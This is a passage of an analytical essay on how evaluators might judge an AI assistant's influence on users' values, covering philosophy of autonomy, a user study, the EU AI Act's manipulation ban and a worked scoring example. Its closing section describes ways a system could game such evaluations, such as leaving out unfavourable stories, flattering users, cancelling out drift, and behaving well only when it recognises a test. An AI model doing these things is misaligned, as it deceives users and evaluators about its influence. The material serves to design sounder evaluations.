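The philosopher Steven Wall has proposed a restricted form of neutrality that evaluators could borrow. Under it, a state stays neutral between ideals that its citizens hold and that reason can't rank, but may favour those ideals over unreasonable ones. An evaluator applying this principle would give an assistant no points for shifting the worker's priorities from career to family or back, and would deduct points if it taught the worker to enjoy humiliating people. Evaluators would still disagree about borderline cases, but they wouldn't have to settle the worker's original question, which makes this the most workable of the outcome standards.

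### The claim that process criteria are neutral

A process-based criterion seems to avoid this difficulty because it leaves the conclusion open. The score is the same whether the worker puts family or career first. Philosophers call accounts of autonomy with this feature content-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on such accounts, a preference for dependence or for inherited religious norms can be just as autonomous as a preference for self-reliance. These accounts also help protect people from paternalism, because nobody can dismiss their choices as not really theirs simply for being mistaken.

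Nora Ammann judges influence on people's values by whether they can steer the changes themselves, and defends that power with arguments from John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Mill argued that people have often been sure of what was right or worthwhile and turned out to be wrong, and that some of today's certainties are probably wrong too, though nobody knows which. He concluded that people should act on their best current understanding while protecting everyone's ability to change their minds. Mill made this case for free speech, and later writers extended it to people's plans for their lives.

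Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Someone behind the veil wouldn't know whether they will be a contented believer, a believer with growing doubts, or a career-minded worker who is starting to wonder about a parent, so Ammann argues that they would want rules that protect everyone's freedom to revise their values. Ammann also draws on Kant's principle that people should act as they would want everyone to act, which implies that anyone who wants this freedom for themselves should want it for others.

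Each argument has a premise that some people reject. Mill assumes that people correct their moral views through experience and debate. Someone who believes that God has revealed how to live can agree that human opinion keeps changing, and see this as a reason to trust revelation instead. Rawls assumes that people can set aside their deepest commitments when they choose rules. Feminist philosophers have often objected to this picture of a chooser without relationships or a history.

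Mill's and Rawls's arguments also support protecting people's ability to revise their values, without showing how often people should use it. Someone can be free to revise their values and never feel the need. The arguments therefore give more support to a standard that checks whether the worker could reconsider than to one that gives credit for reconsidering.

### Loyalty, obedience and revelation

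Suppose the worker belongs to a religious community in which adult children obey their parents and take hard decisions to an elder. The worker asks the assistant what their tradition requires, accepts the answer and moves home. This conversation would score poorly under a standard that rewards independent weighing, although the worker may regard that as a kind of pride. The case illustrates Lang's objection to the standard of independent reason.

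*A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) cites anthropological research on such a conflict among the Urapmin, a society of about 400 people in Papua New Guinea. Christian individualism conflicted with the value they placed on relationships, which left people unsure how to share communal tasks. If someone in that position asks an assistant for help, replying "What do you want for yourself?" already favours individualism.

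Work on relational autonomy offers a partial answer. These accounts reject the idea that autonomous people are self-sufficient, and many stress that people learn to govern their lives through relationships with parents, teachers and friends. Consulting an elder needn't count against the worker's autonomy. Uma Narayan goes further, counting a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious impairment and nobody has literally coerced them. She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion. They recognise that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the propriety and standing it gives them.

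Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is harder. She moves to a new city for her husband's job, rarely forms interests of her own, and counts them as less important than his when she does. She isn't torn about this. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, describes the puzzle as how a concept of choice can explain "the choice not to choose". On Marilyn Friedman's procedural account, such a woman may be autonomous if she has reflected on her values and endorsed them, though less so than someone who rejects subservience. On strong substantive accounts, nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient.

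A substantive account would let an evaluator object to an assistant that encourages servility. But it writes approved values into the definition of a good process, and people will disagree about those values as they did about end states. It can also weaken people's protection from interference. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that accounts which make autonomy depend on acceptable social conditions lead to perverse conclusions when people use them to set limits on paternalism. If oppressed people don't count as autonomous, respect for autonomy no longer gives others a reason not to interfere with their choices.

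Andrea Westlund proposes a test that falls between these positions. Under it, people may commit themselves to norms that subordinate them, provided they are answerable to others for that commitment. An evaluator could ask the worker why they trust the elder. The worker would pass with a reply that draws on faith and experience, even if they had never considered living any other way. The test still requires people to answer when questioned, which some traditions discourage, but it requires far less than independence.

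### Liberal replies

Political liberals say they can protect people's power to revise their values without claiming that an independent life is best. They want principles that citizens with very different ideas of the good can all accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls considered religious groups that wish to live apart from the modern world. He asked that their children learn, for example, that they have liberty of conscience and that leaving the faith isn't a crime. A similar standard for the assistant would let the worker obey the elder. It would require only that the assistant doesn't hide other views and that the worker can stop or reconsider.

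Liberal perfectionists accept that they are taking a position on what makes a life good. Wall writes in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with the perfectionist view that the state has a duty to promote its subjects' good. Autonomy was central to Raz's idea of that good. An evaluator who agreed could state openly that the process standard favours people who govern their own lives, and defend that preference. This is more candid than calling the standard neutral, but it gives a community that values obedience no reason to accept the score.

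The two camps also disagree about what respect requires. Raz argues that people can revise their views, so respecting a person doesn't mean respecting every view they now hold. On this view, an assistant may tell the worker that obeying the elder is a mistake, as long as it gives valid reasons. Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so central to their search for meaning that a government that denigrates those doctrines treats the people who hold them as lesser citizens. An assistant that followed Nussbaum would avoid denigrating the worker's faith.

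Some of the case for neutrality applies only to governments. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* sets out an argument by Gerald Gaus that starts from the premises that unjustified coercion is wrong and that political power is coercive. This argument doesn't extend to an AI app, because users can close it. But a developer with millions of users can influence far more people than any priest or relative can, so an evaluator can't dismiss the concern entirely.

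Liberals can add that communities that value obedience also have reasons to oppose manipulation. An assistant that quietly weakened a believer's faith would wrong that believer by the community's standards as well as by Mill's. Rules against deceiving people and exploiting their weaknesses can therefore gain much wider support than criteria that reward independent thinking. Evaluators should report results for the two separately and treat independent reasoning as an ability to check for.

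### A neutral prompt that moved people one way

An assistant can also inadvertently take sides, even when instructed to stay strictly neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. One concerned a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two hours away but provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A shared prompt told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and forbade them to advocate values or recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

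Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation gave more weight to personal concerns, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it appeared with all three models. Most of it came from people giving higher priority to achievement and power. Their unadjusted ratings of concern for others changed little. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system.

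A shift that fades within the hour is too brief to count as value change. But it happened while people were deciding what to advise, and a worker who resigns or signs a lease that evening can't easily reverse the decision. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict how much they shifted, so asking users whether the assistant seemed fair might not reveal its influence.

It isn't clear that the models caused the shift. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the summary, and a few more minutes of thinking might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect a connection with the Western, individualistic values that earlier studies found in language models, but they didn't test this explanation. The result also doesn't show that the advice got worse. People may at first have given too little weight to the carer's own life. An evaluator would need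 to know the right weight to call the shift a bias, and a process-based criterion was supposed to leave that question open.

### Careful reasoning that leads to cruelty

A manager spends months asking an AI assistant what the strong owe the weak. The assistant makes no false claims, raises the main objections and never flatters the manager. The manager answers each objection, correctly points out that no argument for equal concern has convinced everyone, and comes to believe that suffering outside their own family doesn't matter. The manager then starts humiliating junior staff and sees nothing wrong with it.

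An evaluator who uses a purely process-based criterion must approve of the assistant's influence here, though this approval doesn't imply that the manager's values are good.

Some philosophers would deny that the case is possible. Kant thought that rational beings make the moral law for themselves, so fully rational thinking could not lead to cruelty. Susan Wolf discusses JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up to share his father's values completely. Procedural accounts may have to count JoJo as autonomous. Wolf argues that he isn't free, because his upbringing has undermined his capacity to tell right from wrong. She also equates the demands of morality with those of reason. On this view, the manager must have made a mistake somewhere. But if the evaluator can identify the mistake only from the cruel conclusion, they are applying an outcome-based criterion.

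A weaker but more useful version of this response is that a cruel conclusion is a good reason to reread the conversations, although rereading them may reveal nothing wrong. People who reach cruel conclusions have often failed to imagine what their victims go through, and Schaefer and Savulescu include empathy among the abilities that good moral reasoning needs.

An evaluator can instead add a limit on content, and count any move towards cruelty against the assistant however it came about. Raz thought that some ideals are "worthless and demeaning" and that governments may act to curtail them. Such a limit is less paternalistic than ranking careers and families, because the manager's values harm other people. But the criterion would no longer be purely about process. Mill's argument from past mistakes also applies to these limits, since evaluators in earlier centuries would probably have included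 religious doubt and homosexuality. Restricting the limits to serious harm to others reduces the risk of repeating such mistakes.

The last response is to accept the result. Defenders of content-neutral accounts distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself rightly, and the manager has done only the first. Friedman notes that autonomy isn't the only value, so someone can approve of how the manager reasoned and still condemn the conclusion. Accepting the result keeps the meaning of a process score clear. But a process score alone is a poor basis for releasing a product, because an assistant that honestly talks people into cruelty could pass. It seems best to check separately for a few cruel outcomes, so that the evaluator can object to them without marking down the manager's reasoning.

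### One model and many people

Suppose a million people have honest conversations about work and family with the same model. Each person weighs the arguments, can defend their conclusion and is glad of the help. If the model tends to raise the same considerations in the same order, their values may still grow more alike. Every conversation would meet a process-based criterion, and each person's resulting values, judged individually, might meet an outcome-based one too.

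People also disagree about whether this would be a loss. Nickel points out that the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats lasting, serious moral disagreement as a lack of progress. Wider agreement that women have equal rights, for example, is hardly a cause for regret. But agreement is better evidence of progress when people reach it independently. If a million users agree because they consulted the same source, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what that source provided.

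Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, give a mathematical version of this concern. In their model, an AI system learns from the beliefs of $N-1$ people and reports a combined view, which each person treats as independent evidence. Everyone therefore counts their own opinion twice. If $\lambda_1$ is the AI system's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI system, the group settles on a false answer whenever

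$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's view as much as one's own. The model describes people estimating a quantity that has a correct value, so it fits beliefs better than values. But the same double counting could make people overconfident that everyone shares their priorities.

Most of the evidence for such narrowing concerns wording. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review, reports less variety of style in AI-written text, and declining variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. But people with different convictions can use the same phrases, and an AI-polished essay may hide its writer's values without changing them.

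The evidence about ideas is less settled. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" in which different models give nearly the same answers. For example, the models' metaphors about time fell into two groups, describing time as either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them, followed by many rarer images, so the answers were concentrated but didn't form two groups. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of paired answers that expressed different ideas exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold simply because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers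 to these prompts would be.

Models seem to express a narrow range of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the value profiles of language models with those of people and found that the models clustered at the edge of the human range, more tightly than any human population. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses the term "value homogenization" for the risk that models consistently amplify some values and suppress others. Neither result shows that users come to share the models' values.

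Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts related to morality, politics and religion were in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards when new versions of the models replaced old ones, although the researchers call this early evidence and can't yet explain it. The topics people write about may not show what they value. A student who asks about euthanasia for an essay may have no view on it, and two people who both write about family may value it very differently.

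Rahman and colleagues measured people's values directly. Despite the common shift, they found no sign that people's rankings of their values became more alike. The advice people wrote didn't become more alike either, although people borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations. By the third dilemma, however, people differed less than the control group in how sharply they separated their most important values from their least important ones. The study lasted only about half an hour, and with 50 people in each group, it could have missed a modest convergence.

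There is reasonable evidence that AI systems make wording more uniform, but the evidence that they do the same to ideas is disputed, and there is very little evidence about people's values. Even if people's values don't become more alike, a shift in the same direction could still matter. If everyone came to care slightly more about their career, people would differ as much as before, but a community that relies on adult children to look after their parents might no longer have enough people to do it.

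Trying to preserve variety directly would mean steering some users for the sake of a statistic. For example, a developer who noticed that many users were putting their careers first might have the assistant favour family in the next thousand conversations. A process-based criterion should count that against the assistant. Giving every user a wider range of considerations is easier to defend. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied, so developers may be able to do this without retraining them. They would still need to check that the added considerations reflect different values rather than repeat the same advice in new words.

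## Reaching a verdict with both criteria

A developer deciding whether to release an assistant needs a single answer, but an evaluator who applies both criteria may reach two different ones. For example, the conversations may be honest while users' values grow more alike, or manipulative while users end up content. The evaluator should decide how to combine the results before seeing them, because afterward it is too easy to choose whichever rule gives the preferred verdict.

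### Four ways to combine the criteria

The strictest rule is to fail a system if either its process or its outcomes are bad. The most lenient is to fail it only if both are bad.

Another option is to combine a process test (the gate) with a minimum standard for outcomes (the floor). A system that fails the process test fails overall, however good its outcomes are. A system that passes it fails only if users fall below the minimum, for example by losing their health or coming to enjoy cruelty. This resembles failing a system on either criterion, but the outcome standard is much less demanding, so the evaluator doesn't have to rank career against family.

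The last option is to use outcomes only as a reason to investigate. If users' values change in an unexpected way, the evaluator reviews the conversations to find out why, and fails the system only if there was a fault in the process.

The table applies each rule to the four versions of the worker's story, assuming an assistant treats most of its users the same way.

| Rule | Honest talk, worker glad | Honest talk, worker ruined | Guilt trip, worker glad | Guilt trip, worker ruined |
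|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail on either | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Fail only on both | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gate and floor | Pass | Fail, because health and friends are on the list | Fail | Fail |
| Outcomes as an alarm | Pass | Review, which finds no fault | Pass, because nothing sets off the alarm | Review, then fail |

The rules also produce different error rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the process test and the outcome test each fail a good system 10% of the time and pass a bad one 20% of the time, and that their errors are independent. An evaluator who rejects any system that fails either test will reject a good system with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ and accept a system that is bad in both respects with probability $0.2^2 = 4\%$. An evaluator who rejects only systems that fail both tests will reject a good system with probability $0.1^2 = 1\%$ but accept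 one that is bad in both respects with probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$.

Rejecting a system that fails either criterion makes sense for high-stakes uses, such as an assistant for teenagers or people in crisis, where missing a danger is worse than losing a useful product. When rejection carries a heavy penalty, a wrongful verdict does a lot of damage, so it makes sense to reject only systems that fail both.

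Before release, the evaluator has to rely mainly on process, because nobody has yet used the system for long enough to change their values. Akbulut and colleagues also argue for measuring process harm at this stage, because evaluators can already observe a model's behaviour reliably. They add that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so an experiment can only measure mild stand-ins for bad outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for precaution because people can't review the vast number of conversations that follow a release. These are reasons to make release depend on a process check, although a short trial can still reveal some early effects on users.

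Evidence about outcomes becomes available after release, but employers, relatives and the news also affect those outcomes. With an alarm, evaluators can use this evidence to trigger a review without blaming the assistant for everything that happens to its users. The alarm only works if somebody has to carry out the review by a set date and has the power to restrict the product. The review would still find nothing wrong in the case of the manager whose careful reasoning led to cruelty, so the evaluator also needs a floor. Together, a gate before release, an alarm afterwards and a floor throughout cover more cases than any one of them does alone.

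### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's ban on manipulative AI fails a system only on both criteria. It is in Article 5 of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
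2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

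The law also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The conditions on techniques and impaired decisions concern process, and the condition on harm concerns outcomes. The law also includes a baseline, which is the decision the person would otherwise have made.

Suppose the assistant's invented stories of parents who died alone lead the worker to resign, and the worker loses their income and their health. All four conditions could hold, even if nobody at the company intended it. If the worker resigns because of the same stories but no one suffers significant harm, Article 5 doesn't apply, although other laws might. Article 5 also doesn't apply if honest advice leads to the same losses, because the assistant used no forbidden technique.

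A change in values alone isn't enough for the ban to apply. The guidelines mention subliminal influence on people's "value- and opinion-formation", but the harm still has to come from distorted behaviour. If the guilt trip changes what the worker cares about but the worker never acts on it, the ban probably doesn't apply. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls influence on values and opinions a highly subjective criterion that may be hard to apply.

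To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. A small shift in the priorities of a million users would fall outside the ban, even if it mattered a lot to parents who depend on those users. Akbulut and colleagues use a broader idea of harm in their experiments, partly because minor harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society.

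Regulators can act before the harm happens. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the developer could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. It doesn't cover harm from outside causes that the developer couldn't have foreseen, such as depression caused by events in a user's personal life.

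The Commission also calls for a narrow reading of the ban, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and lead to the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such heavy penalties are a good reason to require proof on both criteria before punishing anyone. But because the ban is narrow, complying with Article 5 is weak evidence that an assistant influences people well. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the threshold is high and notes that the ban may allow manipulation that causes no significant harm.

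According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the ban also shouldn't affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. As with advance consent to a coach, what the person agreed to affects which methods are acceptable.

The text on manipulation is still the one adopted in 2024. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that these additions apply from 2 December 2026 and that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines don't cover them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the notice announcing them, the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial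 intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. By early 2026, no authority had announced any enforcement under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret it.

### Developers' rules for their own models

Developers' published rules for their models focus much more on process. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and should encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The document also proposes a test, under which Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable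 telling them how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset to find out. The childhood memories that prolonged the worker's conversations would probably fail this test.

The constitution also considers outcomes. It says Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and should not encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also notes that a model that nudges millions of people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. But it doesn't list the values users ought to end up with, and it warns against paternalism.

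OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its December 2025 edition, a model must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints. This covers omissions, which counting manipulative cues would miss. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants its models to respect people's right to make their own decisions. Outcomes carry more weight for teenagers, whose safety comes before other aims, such as the freedom to explore ideas.

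Both documents therefore resemble a process gate with some protection against bad outcomes. Neither specifies how many manipulative messages are too many, or how large a shift in users' values should prompt a review. They describe how a model should behave, but an evaluator still has to measure whether it does.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator randomly assigns 3,000 people who are torn between career and family to three groups of 1,000. One group uses Assistant A, another uses Assistant B, and a control group uses neither. Everyone rates their priorities before the study and again six months later, on a 100-point scale where higher scores favour career. All three groups start with the same average score and the same standard deviation, 22 points.

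| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's messages with a manipulative cue | 2% | 12% | Not applicable |
| People who can state the best opposing case | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Average shift towards career | +9 | −3 | +1 |
| Users who endorse the change in their priorities | 80% | 85% | Not measured |
| Standard deviation at the end | 14 | 21 | 22 |

The evaluator tries four rules. Under the net drift rule, the evaluator subtracts the control group's shift from each group's shift, which gives $9 - 1 = +8$ for A and $-3 - 1 = -4$ for B. Under the spread rule, the evaluator compares each group's final standard deviation with the control group's. A's is $(22 - 14)/22$, or 36%, lower, and B's is about 5% lower.

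| Rule | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Process only: cues in under 5% of messages, and opposing case no worse than control | Pass | Fail |
| Endorsement of at least 75% | Pass | Pass |
| Net drift of at most 5 points in either direction | Fail | Pass |
| Process gate, then a loss of spread of at most a quarter | Fail on spread | Fail at the gate |

Each of the four rules gives a different pair of verdicts on A and B. Only A passes the process rule, only B passes the drift rule, both pass the endorsement rule, and both fail the combined rule.

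The process rule catches B's manipulative messages and its users' poor grasp of the other side. It doesn't use the final ratings, so A would pass no matter how far its users moved. If cues occur independently across messages, someone who reads 20 of A's messages, 2% of which contain cues, has a 33% chance of meeting at least one, compared with 92% for B. A limit per message can therefore permit a lot of exposure over three months of evening use, so an evaluator should also report how many users met a cue. Still, the 5% limit isn't unusually lenient, since the model that Akbulut and colleagues gave only a hidden goal would have failed it, with cues in 8.8% of its replies.

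B scores higher on endorsement, but its users may be judging the change by values that the guilt trips gave them. The evaluator also didn't ask the control group how they felt about the changes in their own priorities over those six months. If 83% of them were equally happy, neither assistant's figure would mean much.

Under the drift rule, A fails because it moved people too far, regardless of how it moved them. An eight-point shift would count the same whether it came from sound arguments or invented stories. B's pass is also uncertain. If the evaluator compares only the final ratings, the 95% confidence interval for B's net drift runs from about −5.9 to −2.1, so the true drift could exceed the limit. Comparing each person's ratings before and after would narrow the interval.

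The loss of spread shows something about A that its average conceals. Suppose everyone keeps their place in the ranking and the differences between them shrink in proportion. If $x$ is a person's starting score and $m$ is the starting average, their final score is

$$m + 9 + \tfrac{14}{22}(x - m).$$

Someone who started 22 points below the average, and so cared more about family, moves 17 points towards career, while someone who started 22 points above it moves only 1 point. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it doesn't reduce the spread of a whole group, and the control group's spread stayed at 22. On this reading, A barely moved career-minded people and moved family-minded people closer to them.

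That pattern is a reason to examine A's conversations again, but it doesn't prove that A did anything wrong. The evaluator could compare what A told people who started on opposite sides. If A described the cost of a career break to everyone but rarely mentioned what people miss by staying away, it omitted relevant evidence and should fail on process after all. If A covered both fairly, the family-minded users may have learned something about pensions that the others already knew. In that case there might be no fault to correct, though the developer could still try giving everyone a wider range of considerations.

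The most defensible verdict is to reject B and postpone A's wider release until the review is finished. B's failure doesn't depend much on the exact limits. It would fail even if the evaluator allowed cues in 15% of messages, because its users state the opposing case worse than people who used no assistant. A, however, would pass if the evaluator allowed 10 points of drift, or a 40% loss of spread. Whoever sets these limits is judging how much influence is acceptable, and should publish their reasons before the results come in. The figures also don't show whether anyone lost their health or friends, so the evaluator would need another measure to apply a floor.

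### How a system could satisfy each score

Once developers know the pass marks, they may train systems to meet them. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system may learn to manipulate people because manipulation earns good ratings in training, even if its developer didn't intend this. The same can happen when a system is trained on any of the scores in the example.

**Manipulative cues.** If B's developer trained it against the cue count, B could stop writing that a good child would go home. It could instead tell true stories about grateful carers and leave out those who regretted it. Its cue rate might fall from 12% to 2% while its effect on users stayed the same. An evaluator would suspect this if the cues vanished but users still drifted as far and still couldn't state the opposing case. It helps to keep a second rubric, covering omissions, that the developer never uses in training.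 Checking the facts alone wouldn't be enough. The Commission notes that EU judges have held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

An evaluator might test whether users can state the case for the other side. A system could give every user the same paragraph making that case, and most of them might then pass without having thought about it. The evaluator might notice the same wording in hundreds of replies. It would be harder to prepare users for a follow-up question, such as how the argument applies to a friend with young children and no savings.

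**Endorsement.** An assistant could raise this score by flattering users or driving away dissatisfied ones. Suppose 200 of B's 1,000 users quit because they found it oppressive, and 680 of the remaining 800 endorsed the change. That is the 85% in the table, but only 68% of the people who started, which is below the limit. The evaluator should trace those who left and report both percentages. Disclosing the assistant's methods before asking for approval also helps.

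Net drift can be small even when individuals move a lot, because opposite movements cancel out. If B moved half its users 20 points towards family and the other half 14 points towards career, the average shift would still be −3, although users would have moved 17 points on average. The spread could also stay near 21 if B mostly pushed people against their starting views. The evaluator would detect this by comparing how far each person moved with how far people in the control group moved.

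A system could also keep drift low by holding people to their earlier priorities when their circumstances change. This might hardly affect the average drift, because most users' circumstances stay the same. To detect it, the evaluator could check whether users who had a major life change adapted as much as people in the control group who had a similar one.

Moving every user 8 points towards career leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so a limit on lost spread needs to be paired with a check on drift. A system could also preserve the spread artificially by pushing some users further towards the side they started on while drawing others together. The final ratings would be as varied as before, but the variety would come from the assistant rather than from people's own lives. Evidence of this might appear in the conversations if the assistant gave opposite advice to people in similar circumstances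 and nothing they told it justified the difference.

A system that recognises a test can do well on every score. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The Commission lists a system that suspends bad behaviour during evaluation as an example of deception. Article 5 may prohibit such deception if significant harm is reasonably likely. An evaluator can check for this behaviour by comparing test results with a random sample of ordinary conversations from users who have consented. If cues appear in 2% of messages during tests and 9% afterwards, the test result is not a sound basis for the verdict.

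The way an evaluator combines the scores also affects which of them are worth gaming. If a system fails only if it does badly on both criteria, its developer can ignore one of them, for instance by keeping the guilt trips and making sure that nobody suffers serious harm. Failing systems on either criterion removes this option, but a developer may then train on both scores until neither is informative. A gate loses its value if the developer passes it once and then changes the model, so the evaluator should repeat the process test after each major update. An alarm can miss slow change. With a limit of 5 points between quarterly surveys, an assistant could move its users 4 points each quarter, or 16 points in a year, without setting it off. The evaluator should measure drift since the study began as well as since the last survey.
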